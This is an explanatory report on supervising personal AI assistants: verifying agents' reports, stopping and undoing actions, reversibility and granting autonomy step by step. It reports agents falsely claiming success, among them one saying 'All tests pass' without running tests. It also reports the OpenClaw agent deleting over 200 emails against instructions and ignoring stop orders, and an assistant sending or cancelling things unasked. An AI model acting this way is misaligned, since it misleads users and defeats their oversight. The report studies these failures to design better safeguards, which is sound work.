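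In the 2,327 sessions that had all three records, the median index was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But the index rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Part of this follows from the formula, because the index can't be above zero when an agent carries out every planned step in order and the log therefore contains the whole plan. In the sessions with the largest departures, though, the typical report resembled the abandoned plan more than the log. The formula doesn't require that, so it is better evidence that these reports favoured the plan. A user should therefore look more closely at a report when something has forced a change of plan, such as a hotel running out of refundable rooms.

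Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also separate claims about actions from claims about outcomes. One log entry can confirm an action claim such as "I emailed the restaurant", but an outcome claim such as "Your table is booked" needs evidence that somebody or something checked the result. Of 20,641 claims in the coding reports, 62.7% concerned actions and 32.0% concerned outcomes. Nearly all the rest concerned things the agent had not done. In one session, the agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running them.

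They did not estimate how many claims were false, because their automated judge proved unreliable. On a sample of 99 claims, it accepted 37 of the 63 that a person had found unsupported. The judge was a small model from 2025, much weaker than the one behind FaithDetector, but its failure shows why developers should test any such checker against human judgement before relying on it.

### Email, bookings and purchases

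The 37% figure may not apply to personal assistants. Coding reports contain many technical claims, while a report on a dinner reservation may contain only two or three. On the other hand, a developer soon notices a program that doesn't run, but a user may not learn that her reservation doesn't exist until she arrives at the restaurant. Overstated success seems the most likely problem to carry over, since any assistant can mistake finishing one step for finishing the whole task.

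Advani measured how often agents failed a task but claimed success, called false success, in 9,876 simulated customer-service runs. In airline and retail tasks, 45% to 48% of failures were false successes. In one run, the agent told a customer that it had processed a refund of $686, but the database contained no such refund. Because most runs succeeded, false successes made up about 10% of all runs in these two areas. Across the whole set, false successes ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

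In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, agents falsely reported success in only 3% of failures. This suggests that agents make fewer false claims when someone else can see the outcome, although results from one domain can't rule out other explanations.

Advani also examined AppWorld, a set of simulated personal tasks that covers email, calendars, payments and shopping. Agents claimed success in 75.8% of the failed runs in which they stated a result. That figure comes from GPT-4o and other old models, so it is weak evidence about current assistants.

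The calendar experiment used models from 2026. When services changed without warning but their documentation was complete, agents reported 347 of 348 failed runs as done. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested six agents in altered test environments for familiar websites. In about 70% of the failed runs for Amazon, Booking and Gmail, the main problem was that the agent accepted a misleading sign of success. The results of both tests show that agents tend to take a service's "accepted" as proof that the job is done, but both tests were designed to make failure hard to notice, so they don't show how often false reports occur in ordinary use.

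### Evidence from outside the assistant

An action log is better evidence than a report because the model can't edit it. Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that anyone checking a claim about an agent must first name the records that would settle it and who writes them. In an invented example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email. The agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm one email to a press address. But the server that issues approvals has no approval for it, and the mail system's log shows that the email went out. The claim is false, but nobody could have established that from the agent's log alone.

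Some logs include in each entry a digital fingerprint of the entry before it, so that any later change is detectable. This protects existing entries, but as Zhao points out, it can't reveal an action that was never logged. Finding a missing action requires a second record from elsewhere, such as a card statement, a shop's order history, or the mailbox's sent folder if the assistant can't delete messages from it. *Notarized Agents* proposes a more systematic version in which every service an agent contacts signs a receipt that only the agent's owner can read. That would make it much harder for an agent to hide its actions, but only with services that agree to issue receipts.

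With a reliable log, the software can link each claim in a report to the event cited as support. The user has to see that event, because it may be real but not support the claim. In one SWE-chat case, an agent reported "All clean" after a code checker had printed "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." That output shows that the check ran, not that it found no errors, and a later check found one.

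If the log shows no check of an outcome, the report can mark that outcome as unverified. For the dentist's appointment, it might say, "I requested Monday at 9:30 on the practice's booking page. I have not verified whether the practice has accepted." Yang and colleagues warn against penalising false claims alone, because an agent could then score well by claiming very little. The user still needs to know what the assistant achieved.

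The most direct check is independent of the assistant's account. Separate software can copy the calendar or order list before and after a task and list the differences. In the calendar example, the list would have shown a new meeting with no participants. Such a list can't show what the assistant read, and it may include changes that other people made during the task.

A simpler version is to have the assistant read the result back. Xu and colleagues told agents to look up what the service had saved and correct any mismatch before reporting. When the service had changed without notice, this raised success from 46% to 91% with complete documentation, and from 23% to 69% with documentation that didn't explain what the values meant. Telling the agents that the service had changed raised success only to 50%, even with complete documentation. In another test, the service itself returned the saved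 entry after every change the agent made, and success rose from 45% to 79%. But in 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent didn't act on an error visible in the returned entry, which is a good reason to let separate software make the comparison.

### How well people check with better evidence

Two user studies have tested displays that help people check an agent's work. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) presents a tool that picks out the web pages an agent relied on, restores its searches and filters, and highlights the relevant details. If a user asked for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit and the agent searched Highland Park instead, she could see the wrong location and correct it on the page.

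Fourteen people each checked eight of the agent's answers, four with HANSEL and four with an ordinary chat display that linked to the sources. Both included a step-by-step record of the agent's actions. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants had to submit the correct answer in each case.

| | HANSEL | Ordinary display |
|---|---|---|
| Average time when the participant's answer was correct | 130 seconds | 168 seconds |
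| Correct answers overall | 82.1% | 75.0% |
| Correct answers when the agent was wrong | 67.9% | 60.7% |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 6.05 | 4.82 |

The time saving and the rise in confidence were statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not. Greater confidence is a risk if accuracy hasn't improved. Some participants confirmed that the agent had taken the expected steps without checking whether those steps were right. HANSEL uses a language model to choose the pages. In a separate test, it found 86.3% of the pages that human annotators considered relevant, so a user who trusts the selection may miss something important.

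In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Trace2Flow, which turns the record of a finished task into a diagram of connected steps. Twenty people who used AI agents at least weekly each reviewed tasks, such as screening job applicants and sorting customer reviews, with and without the diagram. They judged the result correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram and 7 of 23 without it.

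The diagram helped most when the error changed the structure of the work. In one task, the agent had swapped the destinations of two groups of articles. Five of six people noticed this with the diagram, and one of six noticed without it. The diagram made little difference when the agent had mistaken a fictional place in a CV for a European one: three of six people noticed with it, and two of six without it.

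People who checked only the final output were right in 1 of 10 sessions, while those who compared sources, such as the request and the output, were right in 17 of 23. One participant who missed an error said it was like assuming the summary on a bank statement is correct without checking each entry.

Every task in this study contained an error, so a participant who distrusted everything would have scored perfectly. The results therefore don't show whether the diagram also leads people to reject good work.

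### Whether checking cancels out the time saved

Like constant prompts, checking every report can leave the user with much of the work she meant to hand over. At 130 seconds each with HANSEL, checking 20 tasks a day would take about 43 minutes, compared with 56 minutes using the ordinary display, so most of the checking time remains. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how long the tasks would have taken without an agent, and Wu and colleagues timed follow-up tasks but not the reviews, so neither study shows how much time delegation still saves once the user has checked the reports.

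A rough calculation suggests that checking a report is worth the user's time only if an uncorrected error would lose her more than about 32 minutes. Suppose that one report in ten is a false success, as in the airline and retail tests, and that the user corrects 68% of wrong results, as participants did with HANSEL. If an uncorrected error loses her L minutes, a check saves an average of 0.1 × 0.68 × L minutes, which exceeds the 2.2 minutes the check takes only if L is above about 32. The figures come from different settings, so the threshold is approximate, but it suggests checking a flight booking but not archived newsletters.

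Software can reduce the number of reports that a person needs to check. Advani trained simple programs to recognise wording typical of false success. One program flagged the most suspicious 10% of customer-service runs and caught 72% of the false successes, though half of its flags were false alarms. At 130 seconds each, checking 100 reports would take more than three and a half hours, while checking the ten flagged ones would take 22 minutes. However, the programs were much less accurate when trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse, so a developer would need labelled examples from each kind of work.

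Reading results back doesn't take up the user's time. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, it raised the number of model calls per task from about 3 to 6.5 with complete documentation and to 10.6 without complete documentation. For a task that runs in the background, the user would probably notice only a higher bill or a slightly later report.

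## Stopping, undoing and withdrawing permission

Finding an error is useful only if the user can still do something about it. Suppose the assistant is emailing 30 birthday invitations, and after 12 have gone out the user notices that they say Saturday instead of Sunday. She has four overrides:

| Override | What it does | With the invitations | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Halts what is running | The other 18 emails don't go out | 12 guests have the wrong day |
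| Undo | Restores the earlier state | The party moves back to Sunday in her own calendar | The 12 emails are still in the guests' inboxes |
| Correct | Changes this result and future ones | The 12 guests get a second email, and the assistant checks dates with her from now on | Some guests may read only the first email |
| Revoke | Withdraws access | The assistant can no longer send from her account | The emails it sent and any copies it kept of her contacts |

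She should normally stop the assistant, then undo or correct the damage, and only then decide whether to revoke access, because the assistant can't send the 12 corrections without it. If the assistant is leaking data or following a stranger's instructions, she should revoke access first, because leaving the account open is worse than losing the chance of an easy repair.

### The OpenClaw inbox incident

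In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected OpenClaw to her real email inbox after it had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she told it to suggest what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting messages anyway.

Yue ordered OpenClaw to stop, but it kept deleting emails. Krebs on Security (2026) describes the screenshots she posted of her messages to it. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote on X. She had to run to the Mac mini it was running on, "like I was defusing a bomb". By TechBriefly's count, it had deleted more than 200 emails.

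Two separate things failed. The first was Yue's instruction to wait, which existed only in the model's working text. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the software replaces older parts with a summary, a step called compaction. Her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and the summary left out her instruction. The test inbox had been too small to trigger it, so she could not have learned of this risk from the weeks of good behaviour there. She called it a "rookie mistake", according to Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*.

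Her order to stop failed as well, because it went through the same channel. The software may not deliver a chat message until the current batch of work is finished, and even then the message is just more text that the model has to interpret and act on. Ending the program on the Mac mini didn't require the model's cooperation.

Afterwards the agent apologised and promised, "It won't happen again", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. It also wrote itself a rule to get approval first. A rule in a memory file may last longer than one in a chat, but it works only if the model reads and follows it.

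### Controls outside the model

Yan concludes from the incident that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced limit. Any limit or stop control that the user depends on should therefore work even if the model loses the instruction, misinterprets it or acts against it. This means enforcing it in the software that carries out the tool calls, or in the account itself.

That software would have held every deletion from Yue's inbox until she approved it, whatever the summary left out. Pressing a stop button on her phone would have made the software refuse all further calls. A complete stop also has to end any helper agents, cancel scheduled tasks and discard messages waiting to go out. Otherwise the assistant might appear to have stopped and then send an email an hour later.

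Suppose an assistant deletes two messages a second. If the user needs 90 seconds to reach her computer and stop it, she loses another 180 messages. If she can press a stop button on her phone within five seconds, she loses up to ten. If the assistant needs approval to delete more than 20 messages, she loses at most 20, even if she is asleep and can't press a button.

Such controls are crude. The software can block deletions, but it can't follow an instruction like "finish the reply to Anna, then stop". An abrupt halt can also leave a job half done, such as a trip with a flight and no hotel. But after the software blocks all actions at once, the model can list what is unfinished and propose repairs for the user to approve.

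A control outside the assistant also protects only the routes it covers, so an assistant that can't use the "delete email" tool may still be able to delete messages through a browser. Stopping the assistant does not recall a request that has already reached another company's server.

### What an exact undo requires

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were. There must be a full record of the earlier state, the user must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change.

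Archiving a newsletter meets all three. Moving a dentist's appointment does not, because the practice has to agree to move it back, even if the user can look up the old time in a log. Sending an email does not meet all three either, because somebody else then has it.

Deleting a message removes a copy, but the reader still knows what it said, and the user can't rule out a screenshot or a forwarded copy. She can limit the harm from some disclosures by changing a password or having her bank replace a card number, which makes the old one useless. She has no similar remedy when the message revealed a diagnosis or a quarrel with her sister.

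Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools from 20 collections into five classes of reversibility. They labelled 333 as changing nothing. Of the other 203, they labelled only 31 as exactly restorable and put 115 in the least reversible class, which includes sending content to outsiders. Even these labels may overstate how much can be undone. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, 67 moved to a less reversible class and only six to a more reversible one. The review covered nearly all the tools first labelled as exactly restorable, yet it gave that label to just two. Sufi co-wrote the paper and mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed, so the review is not independent confirmation, but it does show how easily people can disagree about whether an action is reversible.

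Nobody can undo a disclosure, so the software has to catch it beforehand. Waghmare and Sufi tested a guard that, once the assistant has read data in a session, asks the user before any call in that session that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied it to recorded test runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the 29 successful attacks where they could identify the harmful action, the guard would have asked about that action every time, compared with 18 times for a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have asked 1,904 times, nine more than the simpler rule.

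All 11 extra catches came from treating the opening of a web page as a possible leak, since a web address can carry private data to whoever runs the site. The replay can't show whether users would have refused those requests.

### Five ways to make an action reversible

Designers can make many everyday actions easier to reverse, though each method has gaps:

| Method | How it works | Suitable for | What it doesn't cover |
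|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | The assistant prepares the action and the user completes it | Emails, posts, forms, shopping baskets | Mistakes she overlooks when she completes it |
| Hold window | The software waits before carrying out the action | Emails, posts, orders, bank transfers | Urgent actions, and errors she notices too late |
| Trash folder | A deleted item stays recoverable for a time | Emails, files, photos, notes | Items the service has since erased |
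| Snapshot | The software saves a copy before a change | Documents, contact lists, private calendar entries, settings | Anything that has already left her account |
| Compensating action | A second action offsets the first | Bookings, orders, invitations, meetings | Fees, lost places and other people's time |

By reducing the loss from a wrong action, these methods let an assistant act without asking at a lower level of confidence.

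Drafts are the safest option for anything that reaches other people, provided the software saves them. An unfinished form in a browser may be lost when the tab closes. In the browsers that Waghmare and Sufi tested, reopening a closed tab could recover text from a plain text box but lose it from a more elaborate editor in the same browser.

Restoring a snapshot can also erase other people's later work. Suppose the assistant reorganises a shared holiday plan on Monday, and on Tuesday the user's partner adds the hotel's phone number. If the user then restores the snapshot taken before the assistant's changes, the phone number is lost too. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests with text files, restoring the whole file erased the later work in both scenarios where someone else had edited it.

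One remedy is to restore the file only if nobody has changed it since the assistant did. Another is a three-way merge, in which the software compares the snapshot, the assistant's version and the current version, and tries to remove only the assistant's changes. In the tests, this worked when the assistant's changes and the later ones were in separate paragraphs. When they overlapped, the software left the decision to a person, which is what a user would want for a shared plan.

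A compensating action offsets an earlier action but doesn't restore the earlier state. Jason Yeh still faced a $200 fee for cancelling a restaurant booking. Sending "please ignore my last email" may limit a misunderstanding, but the recipient has read both messages. A compensating action can also fail, or it can need its own permission because, for example, cancelling a flight to correct a wrong date may lose the fare. The assistant should therefore check the cancellation terms before it books. A hotel room with free cancellation until Thursday may be expensive to cancel on Friday.

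### A ten-minute hold on outgoing email

Suppose the assistant sends 20 emails a day, and the user would want to stop one in 50. The software holds each email for ten minutes, shows her a notice with the recipient and the text, and sends it unless she cancels. These numbers are illustrative.

If she looks at her phone every 30 minutes, at times unrelated to the emails, she has a one in three chance of seeing a notice before the email goes out. Suppose she recognises 60% of the wrong emails she sees, about the rate at which Yan's participants blocked overreach when they had to approve every action. The hold then catches 20% of wrong emails, or one every 12 or 13 days at a rate of 0.4 wrong emails a day.

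If a wrong email loses her an hour, the hold saves her an average of 4.8 minutes a day. Reading the seven or so notices she sees in time takes about half a minute at five seconds each, so she gains a little over four minutes a day.

The delay reduces this gain. Most recipients won't notice that an email arrived ten minutes late, but if the delay makes her wait an extra ten minutes for one answer a day, the hold loses more time than it saves. A "send now" button largely solves this, because she can read an urgent email and release it immediately.

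A 30-minute hold would give her time to see every notice. It would catch 60% of the wrong emails, or about one every four days, but would delay her emails longer. The software could also vary the hold, keeping emails with attachments or new recipients for half an hour and short replies to someone she writes to daily for a minute or two.

The hold works best for mistakes she can recognise at a glance, such as a wrong recipient or an unfinished message. In *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, Bhatia (2026) describes working on a reply to a company's PR representative through Instinct when the assistant sent it without final approval. Bhatia was in the middle of the conversation, so even a short hold would probably have been enough to stop it.

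A polite email that quotes the wrong price is much harder to catch. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users to judge scenarios in which an agent departs from what its user expects. The failures they rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. The study collected opinions and didn't test what people notice, but the results suggest a hold may catch more of the minor errors than of the serious ones. The average loss from the errors it catches could then be well below an hour.

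If the user doesn't respond, an email on hold goes out when the hold ends, while one awaiting approval stays unsent. A hold is reasonable for confirming lunch with a friend, but an offer to settle with the former landlord should wait for approval.

Gmail's "Undo Send" holds an email for up to 30 seconds. That helps a user who has just pressed Send herself, but it is too short for one who isn't watching her assistant work. An assistant that sends mail through a separate connection may also bypass Undo Send, so the assistant's own software needs to hold outgoing mail.

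### How well undo systems work

In 2024, Shishir Patil and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed GoEX, a system for running actions that a language model generates. They argued that people often find it easier to judge an action's result than to check the command beforehand. GoEX would therefore carry out the action and let the user reverse it. If an action could not be reliably undone, GoEX would limit the possible damage by restricting what the model could reach. They built a prototype, but GoEX was mainly a design for others to build on.

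*POLAR* (2026) describes two later systems that automate more of the recovery. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step when it plans a job, and runs these in reverse order if the job fails. STRATUS has a separate undo agent that works back through a list of completed actions. *POLAR* argues that nobody can inspect the recovery steps until the actions have run. Its own method looks for a sequence of reversing steps beforehand and rejects an action that scores too low on reversibility. The same precaution would help a person booking a trip, who wants to know about a cancellation fee before the assistant incurs it.

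Such systems are still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in 27 of 435 works. Even fewer could reverse a payment or a deletion, which is what most people would probably expect from an undo feature. Many of the 27 restore only the agent's own stored facts or a partly finished job.

Recovery is especially difficult when nobody knows whether an action went through. This can happen when the user presses stop just as the assistant sends a payment request, or when the connection drops before the shop's confirmation arrives. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested lost confirmations in workplace tasks such as renewing a subscription, transferring money and sending messages. They ran each task once normally and once with a fault, in which the service carried out the action but the agent received an error.

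The agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs. For the tasks they could complete normally, they reached the right result in 46.7% of the runs with a fault. When the software simply repeated a failed call, it produced a duplicate action in 53.3% of trials. In five of the 12 tasks, where nothing guarded against duplicates, it did so in every trial.

The standard remedy is an idempotency key, a label that identifies a request so the service can recognise and ignore a repeat. With these keys, the recovery rate rose from 40% to 100% for a subscription renewal and from 65% to 100% for a wire transfer. But only three of the 12 services supported them. Overall, the recovery rate rose from 42.8% to 53.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

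The main experiment used two small Llama models, but Sah and colleagues found the same gap between ordinary success and recovery in newer commercial models. A more capable model may check what happened, but it can't make a shop recognise a repeated order. If a purchase ends without a clear result, the assistant should look at the order history before trying again. If it still can't tell whether the order went through, it should say so to the user.

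### Correcting the result and the assistant

After the user undoes an action, the assistant may make the same mistake again. Suppose it moves a weekly call to Friday because it believes the user is free then, and she moves the call back. If it still believes this, it may move the call again next week. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's context and beliefs from the changes it has made in the outside world, since reversing one doesn't reverse the other.

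The opposite problem occurs if the software restores everything, including the assistant's memory. The call is back in its old place, but the assistant has no record that moving it was wrong. Two recent systems for long tasks avoid this by letting the agent keep some of what it learned. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), an agent that abandons an approach has to give a reason, and it returns to an earlier state with an account of what went wrong. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together but lets the agent keep information from earlier attempts.

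Both systems help an agent recover from its own failed attempts, but a personal assistant also has to learn from its user's objections. When the user reverses an action, the assistant could ask why and offer a few choices, such as "wrong time", "wrong person" or "don't do this without asking". It can correct a wrong time by choosing a new one, but if the user never permitted the action, it may need a new standing rule, which it should store outside the conversation.

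### Withdrawing access

When a user connects her email, the mail service gives the assistant's company a token, a digital key for making requests on her behalf. If she cancels the token in her account settings at the mail service, the service rejects later requests whatever the assistant does. If she disconnects through the assistant's own app, she relies on the company to stop using the token and discard it.

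Under Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026), users can withdraw its access to a Google account through the settings or by starting a conversation with the agent. Given Yue's experience, the settings are the better choice.

A token usually covers only one service, so cancelling it may not stop work in progress. Suppose the assistant has read the user's holiday dates from her calendar and is now contacting hotels. If she withdraws its access to the calendar, it still has the dates and can continue. It may also have her card details, or passwords that she gave it separately. She has to stop the job first, and a well-designed assistant would then list the requests that are still unanswered. Cancelling the token won't notify a hotel that is already holding a room for her.

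Another problem is that an assistant may keep data after a user withdraws its access. In August 2026, Claire Vo, who founded an AI product company, complained that Instinct had sent her a summary of her emails three hours after she disconnected her Google account. The connection was off, but Instinct had kept copies of her emails for later searches. The most recent copy reportedly dated from before she disconnected, so withdrawing access had apparently worked. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1675* makes clear that nobody has confirmed any continued access.

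Under Instinct's policy, which the company revised five days after that incident, deleting data is a separate step from disconnecting. The policy allows users to delete the information collected from Google by deleting their Instinct account. Bhatia, citing users' reports, writes that they have to request deletion through a dashboard.

Deleting data may not remove everything either. Instinct says it doesn't train AI models on Google Workspace data, but it does train them on some other information from users who haven't opted out. Opting out affects only future training, so the company may continue to use models it has already trained on a user's information.

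The evidence for the other complaints varies in strength. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674*, Katie Jacobs Stanton reported that the email Instinct sent without asking broke her trust, and she disconnected Instinct from her account. The company later said it had made changes to prevent some actions. Her complaint rests on her own account, but Bhatia's first-hand report of a similar email makes it more credible. Bhatia signed up in September, after Stanton's complaint, so the problem was probably not limited to the first weeks of testing.

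Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) relays a post on X by a user who asked Instinct for a flight's cancellation terms and found that it had cancelled the flight. This evidence is weaker, because one user's post doesn't establish what happened. If the account is accurate, withdrawing access afterwards would not have restored the seat, but a hold on the cancellation might have saved it.

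### Refunds, disputes and the law

When the software can't reverse a purchase, the user can sometimes cancel it or get a refund under a contract or the law, but these rights have limits. A shop may refund the price but not the delivery charge, and a right to cancel a booking often ends at a deadline or comes with a fee. EU law gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases, but not from hotel bookings or event tickets for a particular date. A payment dispute can help if goods never arrive or a stranger uses the card, but a bank may refuse to treat a purchase as unauthorized if the user gave her assistant the card. Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, can release an individual from the effect of an error she made while dealing with another party's automated system. It applies only if that system gave her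 no opportunity to prevent or correct the error, so she may not be covered if she had to confirm the order before buying. She must also notify the other party promptly, take reasonable steps to return what she received, and not have benefited from it. The section refers to an error made by the individual, so it is unclear whether a mistake by her assistant counts.

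## Reviewing some actions and adjusting autonomy over time

A user can reverse or correct a mistake only if she notices it, and she can't look closely at 200 actions a day. With review by exception, she checks only the unusual or risky actions, plus a few drawn at random. The record of her verdicts also helps her decide which actions the assistant may take without asking.

### Choosing which actions to check

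1. The software logs every action, with its kind, its cost, who receives it and how long the user has to reverse it.
2. It picks out every action that is costly, new in kind, hard to reverse or contested by an automated check. A first payment to a particular shop counts as new, even if the assistant often buys things elsewhere.
3. It draws a few of the remaining actions at random.
4. It shows the user all the selected actions in one batch, with the old and new states side by side, while she can still change them.
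5. She marks each one "right", "wrong" or "ask me next time". The actions she didn't see stand, but the software doesn't count them as correct.

Some actions need review before the batch, such as an important email, which the user should see in an approval prompt or during a hold window before it goes out. *LatentRiskBench* (2026), which tests agents used by companies, suggests a similar split for automated checks, covering actions with outside effects as they happen and lower-risk ones later or by sampling. Its own check took a median of 0.43 seconds and cost $0.0028 per action. At that price, software could check all 200 actions, more than the user can review, for 56 cents a day.

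*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends having people review actions in batches so that they can judge related actions together. This may partly explain why Claude Code's users reject whole plans far more often than single actions.

The software should draw the random sample of actions to review instead of asking the model to do it. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) tested agents told to send about 1% of requests, chosen at random, to human review. As the title indicates, models are poor at this when their inputs are shared or follow a pattern, a problem an ordinary random number generator doesn't have.

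### What a random check can find

Suppose 2% of the assistant's actions are wrong, or four errors on an average day. A random check of 20 actions has a 33% chance (1 − 0.98^20) of including at least one error, so the user would find nothing on about two days out of three. She would need to check 149 actions to have a 95% chance of seeing an error.

Random audits work much better when faults are common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates that if a quarter of the work is faulty, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one fault. If 2% is faulty, the chance falls to 29%. The paper therefore recommends using signs of risk to choose what to audit when faults are rare, while keeping some random audits to track trends.

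Sampling should also favour high-stakes actions. Suppose an assistant takes 200 actions a day, each with a 2% chance of error. An error in any of 10 high-stakes actions loses the user 100 minutes, an error in any of the others loses her 5, and she can fully repair any error she sees. Checking 20 actions at random saves her an average of 3.9 minutes a day, while checking all 10 high-stakes actions and 10 of the others saves 21. If each check takes half a minute, she ends up about 6 minutes worse off with the random review and 11 minutes better off with the targeted one.

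Only one of those 21 minutes comes from the 10 random checks, which take 5 minutes. The checks are useful mainly because they can reveal a problem among actions that nobody thought were risky, and two a day may be enough for that.

### What 300 actions without an error can prove

If the assistant's true error rate were 1%, the chance of checking 300 actions and finding no errors would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. Finding no errors in 300 checked actions therefore supports, at 95% confidence, an error rate below about 1%. One error among the 300 raises that limit to about 1.6%. For other long runs without errors, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of actions checked.

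The track record an assistant needs depends on how much of the user's time a mistake would waste. In the earlier example, where a question takes half a minute and a mistake wastes 10 minutes, the assistant can act without asking if its error rate is below 5%. A record of 59 checked actions with no mistakes supports that. If a mistake wastes 200 minutes, the error rate has to be below 0.25%, and supporting that takes about 1,200 checked actions with no mistakes. A user who books two trips a month would need 50 years to collect them. For rare actions where a mistake would waste a lot of time, a track record can't replace approval or a spending cap.

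The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but an assistant often makes one decision that affects many actions. Suppose the 300 actions are archived newsletters from 12 senders, and the assistant decides once per sender. The user has then checked only 12 decisions, so the assistant could still be wrong about as many as 22% of senders.

It also assumes that future actions resemble the ones she checked. Summer Yue's weeks of trouble-free testing in a small inbox did not predict what happened in her real one. Similarly, a good record of handling newsletters is weak evidence that an assistant will handle invoices well.

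Finally, the person checking has to notice the errors. If she notices all of them, 300 checked actions with no errors found support an error rate below 1%. If she notices 60%, roughly as in Yan's study, the limit rises to 1.7%. If she notices 13.6%, as in Anthropic's study of paid testers, it rises to about 7%.

### Raising and lowering autonomy

An assistant's reliability at moving appointments is little evidence that it can buy flights well, so its autonomy should increase separately for each kind of action. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026), written by two employees of the AI company Pheo, proposes four stages for each skill. The agent first only observes, then writes drafts that a person reviews in isolation, then prepares work that takes effect once a person approves it, and finally acts alone under monitoring.

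After the observation stage, promotion requires that the share of outputs a person had to correct be below a set limit and lower than it was three review periods earlier. If a reliable automatic score is available, enough outputs must pass that too. A person must then explicitly authorize the promotion. Demotion needs no authorization, and a demoted agent must meet all the conditions again.

Taken literally, the requirement for improvement would block the promotion of an agent that never needed correcting, because its correction rate can't fall below zero. A low, stable error rate should be enough. Weber and Taneja's small pilot used another model to score the quality of written advice, so it doesn't show whether these promotion rules work.

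A personal assistant could start by asking before it moves each personal appointment. After the user has checked 59 moves without finding an error, the assistant shows her the record and asks whether it may move such appointments without asking first. If she agrees, the software stores the permission as a standing rule, and she reviews later moves by exception. If she ignores the question, the assistant keeps asking before each move.

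Other proposals follow a similar pattern. *Soei* (2026) describes levels of autonomy for coding agents in which a person first approves every edit, later reviews only unverified or contested claims, and eventually checks a sample of the work. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working system that runs scientific computing jobs. Its agents can read data and edit files in the user's own folders without approval, but a person must approve every job they submit. The developers would want evidence that the agents can reliably resubmit repaired jobs before letting them do so unattended.

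An assistant should lose autonomy faster than it gains it, because a few unnecessary prompts usually harm the user less than a series of unnoticed mistakes. Trust also recovers slowly after a lapse. After one serious error, or any action the user had forbidden, the assistant should go back to asking before it takes that kind of action. Applying the same rule to trivial errors would be impractical, because an assistant that takes ten actions a day with a 1% error rate would lose its autonomy about every ten days.

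For minor errors, the software could instead return to asking after two errors in 50 checked actions. This would happen in about 9% of groups of 50 if the true error rate were 1%, and in 97% if the rate had risen to 10%.

The assistant should also go back to asking when its model changes, because the old record covers only the old model's behavior. The calibration tests showed that a new version can err in the opposite direction from its predecessor. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates access from autonomy, so an agent can keep legitimate access to a service even when current evidence no longer justifies letting it act alone. After an update, the user wouldn't have to reconnect her calendar, but the assistant would need her approval before changing it.

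That could become tedious if the model changes every few weeks. *Soei* proposes replaying recorded work to find out whether a new model does worse. A personal assistant's software could have the new model make 60 past decisions again, without carrying any of them out, and compare its choices with the ones the user checked. If the choices match, the user could restore the permission with one answer.

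### How people change their supervision with experience

Users often grant autonomy without any such record. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how developers used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, when users had to approve each action manually by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%.

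Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. People with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns (stretches of work before Claude stops), compared with about 9% for more experienced users. Anthropic explains this as a shift from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

The figures fit that explanation but don't prove it. A user who approves every action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so she has less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks. People who reach 750 sessions probably liked the product more from the start than those who gave up after ten, so the figures don't show how much any one person changed.

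Programming suits this style of supervision because developers can test the result. A person whose assistant handles email can't test whether a reply offended somebody. Developers also tend to watch Claude Code while it works, whereas a personal assistant may act while its user is asleep. The user might therefore adopt automatic approval without watching what the assistant does.

### What the assistant can learn from one correction

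An override shows that the user wanted something different, but not why, so an assistant that counted every interruption as a mistake would misjudge many of them. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions in Claude Code. In 32% of cases, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user had enough help to continue alone, and in 5%, the user was changing the requirements.

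Suppose a user lets her assistant accept meeting invitations when she is free. It accepts a call with a supplier on Thursday at 6 pm, and she cancels it. The assistant may have been wrong about her working hours or about the supplier. She may also have changed her mind, or have theatre tickets that aren't in her calendar. Here are three rules it could draw from the cancellation, and what each would mean for the next two invitations:

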